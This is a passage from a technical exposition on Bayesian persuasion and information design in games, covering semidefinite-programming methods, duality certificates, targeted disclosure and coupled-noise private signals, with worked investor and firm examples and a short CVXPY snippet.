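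Many practical problems have only a few possible states, so arguments based on densities don't apply. Sayin and Başar (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion with State-Dependent Quadratic Cost Measures*, show that the designer's problem is still linear if we choose the right matrix. Suppose we draw two states independently from the agents' posterior belief after each message. Let Nᵢⱼ be the probability, averaged over messages, that the first draw is state i and the second is state j. The average of a product such as x₁x₂ is then the sum, over all pairs (i, j), of Nᵢⱼ times the first component of state i times the second component of state j. The designer's payoff is therefore linear in N.

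For example, suppose the state is equally likely to be any of the four corners of the unit square, and the designer announces the sum of its components. The agents learn the state if the sum is 0 or 2, so N has an entry of 1/4 for each of those corners. If the sum is 1, two corners remain equally likely, and each of the four possible pairs of draws has probability 1/8. The average of x₁x₂ is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, compared with 1/4 if the designer discloses nothing.

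A matrix N comes from some signal exactly when each row sums to the prior probability of the corresponding state and N is completely positive, meaning that N = BBᵀ for some matrix B with no negative entries. Maximising a linear function over such matrices is hard when there are many states. Replacing complete positivity with the weaker condition that N be positive semidefinite with no negative entries gives a semidefinite programme, which is easier to solve. Sayin and Başar find that this gives the exact answer with up to four states. With more states it gives an upper bound on the gain, and they use successive approximations to approach the exact solution. They also bound the error from replacing a continuous distribution with a finite grid.

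### What the designer loses by going public

Miyashita and Ui show that the best public signal is worse than the best private signals for almost all payoffs. Proving that a signal is best among all signals requires one number for each agent, a multiplier on that agent's obedience constraint. With n agents and m state components, the multipliers must satisfy nm linear equations for the best public signal to be best among all signals. If there are two or more components, there are more equations than multipliers, so usually no solution exists.

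With one component the numbers are equal, so the best public signal may be the best signal overall. In the two-investor game with c = 4/3, fully informed investors choose a total investment of 2ω/3, which is the designer's ideal. Miyashita and Ui's formulas imply that full disclosure is also best for every larger c. But when c = 1, telling only investor 1 the state does better, as in the previous section's comparison.

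In the sales-agent example, where the state has two components, private signals can do better than the best public signal. Let γ = 1 and δ = 5 as before, but let ω₁ and ω₂ be normal with variance 1/12. The best public signal still reveals the average of ω₁ and ω₂, with a gain of 0.083. Suppose instead that the principal privately recommends 0.575ω₁ + 0.486ω₂ to agent 1 and 0.486ω₁ + 0.575ω₂ to agent 2. An agent who receives the recommendation r expects the local market condition to be 1.014r and the other agent's action to be 0.986r. The best response is the average of the two, r, so both agents obey. The gain rises to 0.091 because each action now leans slightly towards the agent's own market. This reduces the loss from missing the market by 17%, which outweighs the extra coordination loss.

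## Compute the best private signals and prove them optimal

The private recommendations to the two sales agents do better than any public signal, but other private signals might do better still. The designer needs a way to search all private signals at once and a proof that none beats the result. When payoffs are quadratic and the state is normal, a standard optimisation routine does the search and produces the numbers needed for the proof.

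### The programme

Miyashita and Ui turn the search into a semidefinite programme, the same kind of problem as the one for public signals. The designer sets it up in five steps:

1. List the unknowns, which are the variances and covariances of the actions and each action's covariance with each state component. With n agents and m components there are n(n + 2m + 1)/2 of them.
2. Write the designer's expected payoff as a linear function of the unknowns. A term pᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ in the payoff becomes pᵢⱼCov(aᵢ, aⱼ), and a term wᵢₖaᵢωₖ becomes wᵢₖCov(aᵢ, ωₖ).
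3. Add one obedience equation for each agent.
4. Require the joint covariance matrix of the actions and the state to be positive semidefinite.
5. Maximise with standard software, then build the recommendations from the solution by regression, as before.

The game with two investors, in which the designer's payoff is cωA − A², has five unknowns and two obedience equations. Miyashita and Ui use CVXPY, a free Python package, and in that package the whole programme takes a few lines:

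```
import cvxpy as cp

c = 1
M = cp.Variable((3, 3), PSD=True)   # rows: a1, a2, state
payoff = c*(M[0,2] + M[1,2]) - (M[0,0] + 2*M[0,1] + M[1,1])
rules = [M[2,2] == 1,
         M[0,2] == 2*M[0,0] + M[0,1],
         M[1,2] == 2*M[1,1] + M[0,1]]
problem = cp.Problem(cp.Maximize(payoff), rules)
problem.solve()
```

The best gain is 0.25 when c = 1 and 0.889 when c = 2. When c = 1, several covariance matrices reach 0.25, so two solvers may return different signals that are worth the same to the designer.

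Ui introduced this formulation in a 2020 working paper and explains there why it helps. If each agent has a few possible actions, the designer's problem is a linear programme with one variable for each combination of actions and state. With continuous actions, the number of variables is infinite. Approximating the two-investor game with a grid of 101 values for each action and for the state would take more than a million variables, while this formulation needs only five.

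The programme can also include further linear constraints on the covariances. For example, if a regulator caps the variance of total investment at 0.16, the cap adds one line to the code and lowers the best gain at c = 1 from 0.25 to 0.24. Total investment is then 0.4ω.

Miyashita and Ui solved the programme for four investors who affect only their neighbours in a network. They tried a network that links everybody, a ring, and a star with one investor at the centre, and in each case the designer maximised the investors' total payoff. In every solution, the four recommendations together revealed the state exactly, even when each investor alone learned only part of it. The proof of optimality explains why.

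### Why normal signals lose nothing

The regression in the last step always produces a normal signal. When the state is normal, this doesn't lower the designer's payoff, because the obedience conditions imply that for any signal there is a normal signal with the same covariance matrix and therefore the same value.

For example, suppose the designer tells both investors only whether ω is above or below zero. The posterior mean is then 0.798 or −0.798, so its variance is 0.637. At c = 1, the gain is 2/9 of that variance, or 0.141. A public announcement of ω plus a normal error with variance 0.571 gives a posterior mean with the same variance, so the gain is the same.

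Economists had mostly assumed normal signals for convenience. They had found the best mix of a public message and private messages with independent errors, and Bergemann and Morris had found a symmetric normal signal that maximises the profits of competing firms. Miyashita and Ui point out that nobody had shown whether an asymmetric or non-normal signal could do better, and they prove that none can in symmetric games with finitely many agents and a common normal state.

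### Put a price on obedience

To prove a signal optimal, the designer needs an upper bound on what any signal can achieve. The bound comes from the obedience constraints.

Investor i's marginal payoff is ω − 2aᵢ − aⱼ. Under every obedient signal, the product aᵢ(ω − 2aᵢ − aⱼ) averages zero, which is the covariance condition again. The designer can therefore choose any numbers λ₁ and λ₂ and add

λ₁a₁(ω − 2a₁ − a₂) + λ₂a₂(ω − 2a₂ − a₁)

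to the payoff. The expected payoff from every obedient signal stays the same. Now forget about obedience and imagine somebody who knows ω and chooses both investments to maximise this adjusted payoff. In each state, that person does at least as well as the average of whatever an obedient signal would recommend. Their expected payoff is therefore at least as high as the designer's under any obedient signal, which makes it an upper bound.

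The numbers λᵢ are called multipliers, and the dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the lowest upper bound. Multipliers are admissible if the adjusted payoff has a maximum. For example, λ₁ = λ₂ = −1 is not admissible at c = 1, because the adjusted payoff is then a₁² + a₂², which the informed person could make as large as they liked.

For the general model, collect the multipliers in a diagonal matrix Λ and measure actions and states as deviations from their averages. The adjusted payoff is then

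2aᵀBω − aᵀHa, where H = (ΛQ + QᵀΛ)/2 − P and B = (ΛR + W)/2.

The Lagrangian has a maximum in every state when H is positive semidefinite and the equation Ha = Bω always has a solution. Multipliers that meet these conditions always exist, because Q + Qᵀ is positive definite and setting every multiplier to the same large enough number therefore makes H positive definite. This assumption on Q, which also gives each signal a single equilibrium, thus guarantees a finite bound on the designer's payoff.

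Miyashita and Ui prove strong duality, meaning that the lowest bound equals the best payoff. When agent i's multiplier changes slightly, the bound changes at a rate equal to the average of aᵢ times agent i's marginal payoff, evaluated at the actions the informed person chooses. If the multipliers that give the lowest bound are not at the edge of the admissible set, this rate is zero for every agent. The chosen actions then satisfy the covariance condition, so some normal signal can recommend actions that the agents will follow and give the designer a payoff equal to the bound. If the multipliers are at the edge, the informed person is indifferent between several plans, and at least one of them satisfies the condition.

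A multiplier also measures how much an agent's obedience constraint lowers the designer's payoff. If all the multipliers are zero at the lowest bound, the designer does as well as if they could choose every action directly.

The bound is useful even if a solver stops before reaching the optimum. For example, if it has found an obedient signal worth 0.24 and admissible multipliers that give an upper bound of 0.26, no other signal can beat that one by more than 0.02.

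### The certificate for the two investors

Since the investors are interchangeable, the designer needs only one multiplier λ for both. The pairs (λ₁, λ₂) and (λ₂, λ₁) give the same bound, and their average gives a bound at least as low because the bound is convex in the multipliers. Miyashita and Ui prove the same for any group of interchangeable agents, provided that the designer's payoff and the distribution of the state stay the same when those agents are swapped.

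Adding the two obedience terms and collecting everything in the total A and the difference a₁ − a₂ turns the payoff into

(c + λ)ωA − (1 + 3λ/2)A² − (λ/2)(a₁ − a₂)².

If λ is negative, the informed person can make the difference between the investments as large as they like, so there is no bound. If λ is zero or positive, the best total is (c + λ)ω/(2 + 3λ). Since ω has variance 1, the bound is

(c + λ)²/(4 + 6λ).

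| Multiplier λ | Bound when c = −1 | Bound when c = 1 | Bound when c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| 2/3 | 0.014 | 0.347 | 0.889 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.563 | 1.000 |

Every number in the table is an upper bound, and the lowest in each column equals the best payoff. Minimising the formula over λ gives three cases.

**c between 0 and 4/3.** The multiplier is 0, so the designer's own payoff gives the bound:

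cωA − A² = c²ω²/4 − (A − cω/2)².

The squared term cannot help, so no signal has a gain above c²/4. A signal reaches this if total investment is always cω/2. Adding the obedience conditions gave Cov(ω, A) = (3/2)Var(A) + (1/2)Var(a₁ − a₂) earlier, and with A = cω/2 this becomes

Var(a₁ − a₂) = c − 3c²/4.

A variance cannot be negative, and the right-hand side is nonnegative exactly when c is between 0 and 4/3. For every c in this range, some signal attains the bound. At c = 1, one such signal reveals the state only to investor 1.

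**c above 4/3.** The designer would still like a total of cω/2, but obedience would now require a negative variance. The multiplier is λ = c − 4/3, and the adjusted payoff can be written as

(2c/3 − 4/9)ω² − (3c/2 − 1)(A − 2ω/3)² − ½(c − 4/3)(a₁ − a₂)².

Both subtracted terms are squares with positive coefficients, so the gain is at most 2c/3 − 4/9, which is the gain from full disclosure. Both squares must be zero at the optimum, so both investors must always choose ω/3.

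**c below 0.** The multiplier is λ = −c. The term in ωA disappears, leaving

−(1 − 3c/2)A² + (c/2)(a₁ − a₂)².

Both coefficients are negative, so no signal has a positive gain and the designer should disclose nothing.

Miyashita and Ui's formulas for symmetric games with a common state give the same cutoffs, 0 and 4/3. The argument also extends to n investors who share the project. The only change is that full disclosure becomes optimal at c = 2n/(n + 1), with the multiplier c − 2n/(n + 1) above that cutoff. The cutoff is 1.82 with ten investors and approaches 2 as n grows, because a large group that knows the state invests nearly ω in total.

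### What the agents jointly know

In each case, the informed person's best choice satisfies a linear equation in the actions and the state. Miyashita and Ui prove that this is a complete test. A normal signal is optimal if and only if, for some admissible multipliers,

H(a − E[a]) = B(ω − E[ω])

holds every time, with no exceptions and no leftover noise. For the two investors, H has 1 + 2λ on the diagonal and 1 + λ off it, and both entries of B are (c + λ)/2. With λ = 0, both rows reduce to a₁ + a₂ = cω/2. This fixes the total but not how the investors share it.

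If H is invertible, the state determines every action under the equation, so the best signal contains no random noise. Miyashita and Ui show that the optimal covariance matrix is then unique. This case occurs when c is above 4/3. If B has as many independent columns as the state has components, the actions determine the state, so agents could work out the state exactly by comparing their recommendations.

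When the state is one-dimensional, the best signal either reveals nothing or reveals the state fully to the agents as a group. If B were zero at the lowest bound, the bound would be zero and disclosure could not help. So whenever disclosure helps, B has a nonzero row, and that row gives the state as a weighted sum of the actions.

Each agent alone may learn very little about the state. At c = 0.1, the symmetric signal that recommends 0.025ω + ε to one investor and 0.025ω − ε to the other is optimal, since its gain of 0.0025 equals c²/4. An investor who sees only one recommendation has a posterior variance of the state just 2.6% below the prior variance. The two recommendations together reveal the state exactly, because it is 20 times their sum.

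In the network games, a group smaller than the whole population can sometimes work out the state by pooling its recommendations. Suppose all investors face the same state and have interchangeable positions in the network, and the designer maximises their total payoff. Row i of the equation then involves only investor i and the neighbours. In a ring of 100 investors, any three consecutive investors could therefore work out the state together.

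When agents face different states, Miyashita and Ui use "personal state" for the combination of components that matters to a given agent. They prove that a designer who maximises a weighted sum of the agents' payoffs should always choose signals that together reveal every personal state. If no personal state is an exact combination of the others, the best signals are also unique and free of noise.

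### The certificate for the sales agents

The two sales agents are an example of this kind, although their principal has different aims from theirs. With γ = 1 and δ = 5, agent i's best response is the average of the local market condition ωᵢ and the other agent's action, so obedience requires aᵢ(ωᵢ − 2aᵢ + aⱼ) to average zero. Apart from terms that no signal affects, the principal's payoff is

2a₁ω₁ + 2a₂ω₂ − a₁² − a₂² − 5(a₁ − a₂)².

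Add λ times both obedience terms, and the problem splits into one parabola in the sum of the actions and another in their difference. The informed person chooses

a₁ + a₂ = (1 + λ/2)/(1 + λ) × (ω₁ + ω₂) and a₁ − a₂ = (1 + λ/2)/(11 + 3λ) × (ω₁ − ω₂).

The bound is lowest at λ = −0.109, where the sum of the actions is 1.061 times the sum of the market conditions and their difference is 0.089 times the difference between the conditions. Agent 1's action is therefore 0.575ω₁ + 0.486ω₂, and agent 2's is 0.486ω₁ + 0.575ω₂. These match the recommendations that beat the best public signal, so those recommendations are optimal among all signals, and no other normal signal does as well.

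Here the multiplier is negative because a principal who could choose the actions would make them respond a little less strongly to market conditions than the agents want. Requiring obedience lowers the gain only slightly, to 0.0906, from the 0.0909 the principal could get by setting both actions directly.

### A contract for one informed agent

The informed person who chooses every action was first introduced to derive a bound. Smolin and Yamashita give that person an economic role, and their version of the argument covers any game whose payoffs are smooth and concave in each agent's own action.

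Outside the quadratic-normal case, one number per player is not enough. Obedience has to hold separately for every recommendation a player might receive, so each player's multiplier becomes a function λᵢ(aᵢ) of the recommended action. Smolin and Yamashita describe these functions as a contract between an imaginary principal and a single imaginary agent. The agent sees the state, chooses all the players' actions, and receives the designer's payoff plus the sum of λᵢ(aᵢ) times each player's marginal payoff. (They subtract the sum, which only changes the sign of λ.) The principal chooses the contract to minimize the agent's expected payoff.

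In the two-investor game, the contract term is λaᵢ(ω − 2aᵢ − aⱼ). When c = 2, an agent with no contract would choose a total of ω, or ω/2 from each investor. Each investor's marginal payoff there is −ω/2, so the investor would rather put in less. The contract with λ = 2/3 fines the agent for overshooting, which makes ω/3 each the agent's best choice. When c is negative, an agent with no contract would choose investments of the opposite sign to ω, and the fine is just large enough to make zero the best choice. When c is between 0 and 4/3, the principal offers no contract because obedient investors can produce the agent's preferred total.

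If the designer's payoff also has a linear term, such as bA, the contract needs a constant part. Paying b/3 times each investor's marginal payoff adds (b/3)(2ω − 3A), which cancels bA and leaves a term in ω that averages zero. So the linear term doesn't affect which signal is best, as one would expect because signals cannot change average investment.

Smolin and Yamashita's certification theorem applies when the same joint distribution of actions and state arises both from some signal, when the players follow their recommendations, and from some contract, when the informed agent chooses freely. They prove that the signal is then optimal for the designer, the contract is optimal for the principal, and the two problems have the same value. The contract therefore certifies that the signal is optimal. The proof uses the same two steps as the argument for the two investors. First, no signal can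 give the designer more than the informed agent gets under any contract. Second, the two payoffs are equal under this signal and contract.

They also prove that certificates are universal, meaning a contract that certifies one optimal signal certifies all of them. In the two-investor game at c = 1, the certificate is λ = 0, and under it the informed agent's best choices are the pairs of investments that add up to ω/2. Every optimal signal must therefore make total investment ω/2 in every state. A designer can reject any signal that misses this total without calculating its gain.

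Smolin and Yamashita's multipliers also assign each state a value, equal to the informed agent's payoff in that state. This value measures how much the designer would gain if the state became slightly more likely. In the two-investor game, it is c²ω²/4 for c between 0 and 4/3, so the designer values good and bad projects equally when they are equally far from average, and gains nothing from disclosure when the project is average.

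A certificate need not exist in every game. It exists only if both problems have solutions and there is no gap between their values. This depends on the game and not on the signal, so either every optimal signal has a certificate or none does. Smolin and Yamashita prove that there is no gap under three conditions:

- All payoff functions are continuous.
- The designer's payoff from full disclosure is finite.
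- When the state is restricted to a large enough bounded set, the designer loses nothing by restricting actions to a bounded set too.

They show that symmetric linear-quadratic games meet the conditions and have certificates. In these games, an obedient player's action is bounded when the state is bounded.

Miyashita and Ui's approach covers asymmetric games, and the solver returns the multipliers along with the signal, but strong duality relies on a normally distributed state. Smolin and Yamashita's approach applies to many more games and distributions, but it requires guessing the form of the contract. The guess is easy in symmetric quadratic games, because a contract that is linear in each action, plus a constant, is enough.

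### Beliefs or actions

Both methods choose actions directly, without describing the agents' beliefs. The concave envelope method instead starts from beliefs and derives the actions. Mathevet, Perego and Taneva extend it to several agents in *On Information Design in Games* (2020). They characterise the beliefs that a designer can induce and show that the best distribution of beliefs still comes from a concave envelope, which reduces to Kamenica and Gentzkow's when there is one agent.

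The difficulty with several agents is the number of beliefs that matter. Investor 1 cares about ω, about what investor 2 expects ω to be, about what investor 2 thinks investor 1 expects, and so on. Substituting each investor's best response into the other's gives

a₁ = ½E₁[ω] − ¼E₁[E₂[ω]] + ⅛E₁[E₂[E₁[ω]]] − …

If both investors know the state and each knows that the other knows, every expectation equals ω and the series sums to ω/3. If only investor 1 knows it, every term after ½ω is zero. For a private signal between these extremes, the designer would have to keep track of the whole series. Recommendations avoid this because investor 2's beliefs matter to investor 1 only through investor 1's expectation of a₂, which the covariance condition contains.

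Starting from beliefs is easier when there is only one agent or one public message, because there is only one belief to track. It is also safer when a signal may have several equilibria and the designer worries that the agents will play the worst one. In that case, replacing messages with recommendations can remove information that ruled out a bad equilibrium, as in Whitmeyer's example with the leader and the follower. Mathevet, Perego and Taneva's method allows for this, and they use it to compute the best signal in an investment game where the designer expects the agents to play the equilibrium worst for the designer.

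Working with actions is easier than working with beliefs when the messages are private, each signal has one equilibrium, and a single equation describes each agent's best response. Quadratic games with Q + Qᵀ positive definite have all three features. Even in these games, a designer restricted to a public signal can work with beliefs.

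## Recognise the common forms of optimal private signals

The solver returns variances and covariances, from which it can be hard to see what the designer should tell each agent. In symmetric games, where the agents are interchangeable, the optimal signal often has a simple form. Under targeted disclosure, some agents learn the state exactly and the others learn nothing. Under coupled noise, every agent receives a noisy message about the state, and the errors sum to zero across agents. Both forms suit a state with one component. If each agent has a separate component, the best signal is usually linear disclosure, which gives each agent a different weighted sum of the components and adds no noise.

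### How many agents to inform

The game with two investors extends to N investors in the same project. Each unit invested still returns ω − A, where A is total investment, and the designer's payoff is still cωA − A². Suppose the designer tells k investors the state and tells the rest nothing. The uninformed invest their usual amount, which is 0. An informed investor's marginal payoff is ω − aᵢ − A, so each of the k invests ω − A. Solving gives ω/(k + 1) each and kω/(k + 1) in total. The designer's ideal total is cω/2, and k informed investors produce exactly that when k/(k + 1) = c/2, or

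k* = c/(2 − c).

If there are enough investors, the designer should inform one when c = 1, two when c = 4/3 and three when c = 3/2. No signal can do better, because the ideal total reaches the earlier upper bound of c²/4.

Smolin and Yamashita give a formula for any symmetric quadratic game with a one-dimensional state. Let agent i's marginal payoff be ω + qaᵢ + gā, where ā is the average action and both q and q + g are negative. Let the designer's payoff be hωā + p × (the average of the aᵢ²) + fā², with h not negative. The number of agents to inform is

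k* = N × q(hq − p) / (q(2f − hg) − pg).

Three steps lead to it:

1. Obedience makes aᵢ(ω + qaᵢ + gā) average zero for every agent. The expected average of the aᵢ² is therefore −(E[ωā] + gE[ā²])/q.
2. Substituting this into the designer's payoff leaves (h − p/q)E[ωā] + (f − pg/q)E[ā²], which depends only on the average action. It is largest when ā = ω(p − hq)/(2(fq − pg)).
3. With k informed agents, ā = −kω/(gk + qN). Setting the two expressions for ā equal gives the formula.

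Once the designer's payoff is divided by N, the investment game has q = −1, g = −N, h = c, p = 0 and f = −N, and the formula reduces to c/(2 − c).

The second step finds a maximum only if fq > pg. Smolin and Yamashita's theorem does not list this condition, although the proof needs it. Suppose eight agents each want to match the state, so that q = −1 and g = 0, and the designer's payoff is 0.8ā² minus the average of the aᵢ². The designer should disclose nothing, because the average of the squares is never below the square of the average, so this payoff is never positive. The formula instead gives k* = 5. The applications in their paper all satisfy the condition.

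Another difficulty is that k* may not be a whole number. Smolin and Yamashita show that rounding up loses little when there are many agents and the payoffs, written in terms of the average action, stay fixed as N grows. The investment game is different because each investor responds to the total. When c = 0.4, k* is 0.25, and rounding up to one informed investor gives a gain of −0.05 however many investors there are, so it is better to inform no one.

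### One informed investor, or half the population

When c = 1, the designer maximises the investors' joint profit, A(ω − A), and should inform exactly one of them. The gain is 0.25 for every N. The gain from full disclosure is N/(N + 1)², which is 0.222 with two investors, 0.083 with ten and 0.010 with a hundred. Under full disclosure, all investors put more into a good project, and each ignores how much its own investment lowers the others' returns. When only one investor is informed, the others' investment does not react to the news, so the informed investor responds to it as a sole owner would.

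Disclosure cannot fully solve the crowding problem. If the state has mean μ and one of N investors is informed, their expected joint profit is Nμ²/(N + 1)² plus a quarter of the state's variance. The first term shrinks towards zero as more investors join, because no signal changes average investment. Smolin and Yamashita compare the result with venture capital, where firms build close relationships with a few investors who learn more than the rest, though they acknowledge that this practice may have other causes. The same mathematics describes firms that produce an identical good at constant unit cost, whose total profit is highest when only one of them learns the level of demand.

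Smolin and Yamashita's second application concerns polarisation. N people each predict ω and lose the square of their error, so each predicts their posterior mean. The designer wants to maximise the sum of squared gaps between all pairs of predictions. Any public signal gives zero, because everyone then makes the same prediction. If k people know the state and the others know nothing, k(N − k) pairs disagree, each by the distance of ω from its prior mean. This number is largest when k = N/2, and they prove that for even N no other signal produces more disagreement. Arieli and colleagues had reached the same answer in 2021 for two people and a state with two values.

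### Add errors that cancel

With two investors, c/(2 − c) is a whole number from 0 to 2 only when c is 0, 1 or 4/3. For every other c between 0 and 4/3, coupled noise still achieves the ideal total if the state is normal. The designer recommends

a₁ = cω/4 + ε and a₂ = cω/4 − ε,

where ε is a normal error, independent of ω, with variance c/4 − 3c²/16. The error has this variance because obedience requires Var(a₁ − a₂) = c − 3c²/4, and a₁ − a₂ = 2ε. When c = 0.4, the designer recommends 0.1ω plus or minus an error with variance 0.07, which is the rule with opposite errors from the earlier tables.

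| Signal | Gain | c = 0.4 | c = 1 | c = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 2c/3 − 4/9 | −0.178 | 0.222 | 0.356 |
| One investor informed | c/2 − 1/4 | −0.050 | 0.250 | 0.350 |
| Best coupled noise | c²/4 | 0.040 | 0.250 | 0.360 |

Noise helps because well-informed investors react more strongly to ω than the designer wants. At c = 0.4, the designer wants total investment to rise by 0.2 for each unit of ω, but it rises by 0.67 if both investors are informed and by 0.5 if only one is. If the designer recommended 0.1ω to each without noise, an investor could work out ω from the recommendation and would want to invest 0.45ω. Adding the error from the earlier example makes a high recommendation weaker evidence about ω and partly a sign that the other investor is investing less, so the investor follows it.

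This designer dislikes swings in the total, so most noise would do more harm than good. An error that both investors share moves the total by twice its size, independent errors only partly offset each other, and opposite errors leave the total unchanged. Noisy public messages therefore help only if c is above 2/3, and private messages with independent errors help only if c is above 1/2, whereas private messages with opposite errors help for every positive c up to 4/3. Opposite errors do not reduce the investors' joint profit either, because it depends only on the total.

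Coupled noise and targeted disclosure are closely related. Whenever total investment is cω/2, investor i's best response is

aᵢ = Eᵢ[ω − A] = (1 − c/2)Eᵢ[ω].

Adding these up across investors shows that their posterior means must sum to k*ω, with k* = c/(2 − c) as before. The shares of the state's variance that the investors learn must therefore sum to k*. So k* is the total amount of information to give out, even when it is a fraction. At c = 0.4, k* is 0.25, and each of the two investors learns an eighth of the variance.

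At c = 1, the shares must sum to 1, and the designer can divide them between the investors in any way. For any p between 0 and 1/2, one optimal signal recommends pω + ε to investor 1 and (1/2 − p)ω − ε to investor 2, where the noise ε has variance p(1/2 − p). Investor 1 learns a share 2p of the variance of ω. Setting p = 1/2 tells investor 1 everything, and p = 1/4 gives symmetric coupled noise. All these signals give the designer the same payoff, but the better-informed investor earns more of the profit.

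For more than two agents, Smolin and Yamashita make one independent draw per agent and set each agent's error to their own draw minus the average of everyone else's. These errors sum to zero. With ten investors and c = 1, the designer recommends to each investor ω/20 plus an error with variance 0.0225, and each recommendation explains a tenth of the variance of ω.

Coupled noise also solves the polarisation problem for an odd number of people when the state is normal. Suppose there are three people and the state has variance 1. Telling one or two of them the state and the others nothing gives an expected sum of squared gaps between their estimates of 2. If each person's signal explains half of the variance and the noise terms sum to zero, the expected sum is 2.25, which is the upper bound.

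### What happens when the prior changes

Targeted disclosure does not depend on the shape of the prior. Suppose ω = 3 with probability 0.1 and ω = −1/3 otherwise, so the mean is still 0 and the variance is still 1. At c = 1, an investor who alone knows the state invests ω/2, and the gain is 0.25, the same as for a normal state. A designer who is unsure of the prior, or whose agents will face many different projects, can therefore use the same rule.

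Coupled noise with normal errors fails when the project is a long shot. Suppose the designer recommends ω/4 + ε to one investor and ω/4 − ε to the other, where ε is normal with variance 1/16. This scheme is optimal for a normal state at c = 1. But with a long shot, an investor told to invest 0.6 infers that the project has an 80% chance of being good and wants to invest 0.88 instead. The scheme fails because the investor's expectation of ω is linear in the recommendation only when the state is normal.

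Suppose a certificate, the contract from the previous section, proves that a signal is optimal under one prior. Smolin and Yamashita prove that a signal is then optimal under another prior if the agents obey it and, in each state, it recommends only combinations of actions that the original signal could recommend in that state. How often each state occurs does not matter because the informed person in the certificate chooses the best actions separately in each state. Therefore, if full disclosure is optimal under one prior, it is optimal under all of them.

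The same reasoning rules out signals with independent normal errors when there are finitely many agents. Such errors make every combination of actions possible in every state. For these signals to be optimal, the informed person would have to be indifferent between all of these combinations, and then every signal would be worth the same to the designer.

Coupling can sometimes work without a normal state if the designer redesigns the errors. Suppose ω is 1 or −1 with equal probability and c = 2/3. Then k* = 1/2, so the investors' posterior means must sum to ω/2. The following signal does this:

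| State | Probability in that state | Investor 1's posterior mean | Investor 2's posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω = 1 | 1/4 | 1 | −1/2 |
| ω = 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| ω = −1 | 3/4 | 0 | −1/2 |
| ω = −1 | 1/4 | −1 | 1/2 |

For example, investor 2's posterior mean is 1/2 with probability 3/4 in the good state and 1/4 in the bad one. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, since 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. Each investor invests two thirds of their own posterior mean, and these means always sum to ω/2, so total investment is ω/3, the designer's ideal.

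With the same state and c = 1.2, no signal achieves the ideal total. The two investors' posterior means would have to sum to 1.5 in the good state and −1.5 in the bad one. Each mean lies between −1 and 1, so each would be at least 0.5 in the good state and at most −0.5 in the bad one. Both investors could then tell the states apart, so their posterior means would sum to 2 or −2 instead.

### Large populations and firms that share data

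With very many agents, the designer need not correlate the errors, because independent errors average out. In Bergemann and Morris's 2013 model, each agent's best response is rE[A] + sE[ω], leaving out the constant, where A is the average action. For example, if firms sell into one market at the price ω − 4A and each has a cost of half its output squared, then r = −4 and s = 1. The state ω has variance 1 in this example. A firm's expected profit is half the average square of its output, so more variable output means more profit.

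Under full disclosure, every firm produces ω/5 and the standard deviation of output is 0.20. If each firm instead receives its own message, equal to ω plus an independent error with variance 3, it produces one eighth of its message. The standard deviation of output then rises to 0.25, and expected profit from variation in demand rises from 0.020 to 0.031. The firms gain because they no longer all expand at once. A unit increase in ω raises average output by only 1/8 instead of 1/5, so the price rises by 0.5 instead of 0.2.

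The designer can do equally well by telling a quarter of the firms the exact state and the rest nothing. The informed firms produce ω/2, so average output is again ω/8, and the average variance of output is again 1/16. Miyashita and Ui (2024) prove in *On the Pettis Integral Approach to Large Population Games* that in symmetric games with a continuum of agents, the best such targeted disclosure is optimal among all signals, so the designer only has to choose what fraction of the population to inform. Their proof defines the average using the Pettis integral, which, unlike the ordinary integral, guarantees that the errors of infinitely many agents cancel.

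These results revise Richard Clarke's 1983 conclusion that competing firms should never pool their information about demand. Clarke assumed constant unit costs, and later work found that complete sharing could be best if costs rose steeply enough with output. In these earlier models, each firm can report its own noisy estimate to a trade association, which publishes the same summary to everyone. Bergemann and Morris let the association send each firm a separate noisy report. If r is −1 or above, full disclosure maximises profit. If r is below −1, profit is highest when each firm's information explains a share −1/r of the variance of demand, which is a quarter when r = −4.

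The association's best policy then depends on what the firms already know. If each firm's own estimate has an error variance of 9, it explains only a tenth of the variance of demand. The association can work out demand almost exactly by averaging many such estimates, and should send each firm the result plus a fresh independent error with variance 4.5. The firm's estimate and the message together then explain a quarter of the variance. If the firms' own estimates have an error variance of 2, each already explains a third, and the association should publish nothing, as Clarke recommended. His answer therefore holds when firms are already well informed. Bergemann and Morris note that when there are only a few firms and r is far below −1, the best messages are negatively correlated, as they are under coupled noise.

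### Give each agent a different mixture

Now let the two investors face different returns, so that each unit investor i puts in returns ωᵢ − A, and let the designer maximise their joint profit. Suppose ω₁ and ω₂ are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.98, so that the returns are almost the same. The best signal recommends

1.71ω₁ − 1.48ω₂ to investor 1 and 1.71ω₂ − 1.48ω₁ to investor 2.

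With these weights, the recommendations are close to coupled noise. Each is 0.12 times the sum of the two returns, plus or minus 1.59 times the difference between them. The difference enters the two recommendations with opposite signs, so it cancels in the total, as ε did. Unlike ε, it is relevant to the investors, because it shifts investment towards whoever has the better return. The gain is 0.31, compared with 0.24 under full disclosure. As the correlation approaches 1, the difference turns into pure noise and the signal becomes coupled noise.

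With independent returns, the best signal recommends 0.64ω₁ − 0.44ω₂ to investor 1, while full disclosure leads investor 1 to choose 0.67ω₁ − 0.33ω₂. These two choices are now more alike, but the designer still prefers each investor to see only a mixture of the returns, because an investor who knew both would respond less negatively to good news about the other's return.

Smolin and Yamashita prove that a signal of this kind is optimal in symmetric quadratic games where each agent has a normal state component and the components are not perfectly correlated, except for some borderline payoffs. The designer finds it by minimising the upper bound over a single multiplier. The same method applies to the two sales agents, whose private recommendations are another example of this kind of signal. The optimal distribution of actions is also unique, unlike in the investment game at c = 1. When all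 investors face the same state, the designer may not care who invests, but when their returns differ, moving investment from one investor to another changes the designer's payoff.

Their main application is a platform that recommends prices to two competing firms. Firm i sells ωᵢ − aᵢ + aⱼ/2 units at price aᵢ, and its cost is the square of its output. The demand shocks ω₁ and ω₂ are independent and have the same variance. The platform maximises a weighted average of consumer surplus, with weight δ, and the firms' profits, with weight 1 − δ. At δ = 0, its recommendations raise each firm's price by 0.87 per unit of the firm's own shock and by 0.36 per unit of its rival's. At δ = 1, it gives the firms no information about the shocks.

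The best recommendations change abruptly when δ passes 11/18, or about 0.61:

| | Just below 11/18 | Just above 11/18 |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the firm's own shock | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Response to the rival's shock | 0.31 | −0.27 |
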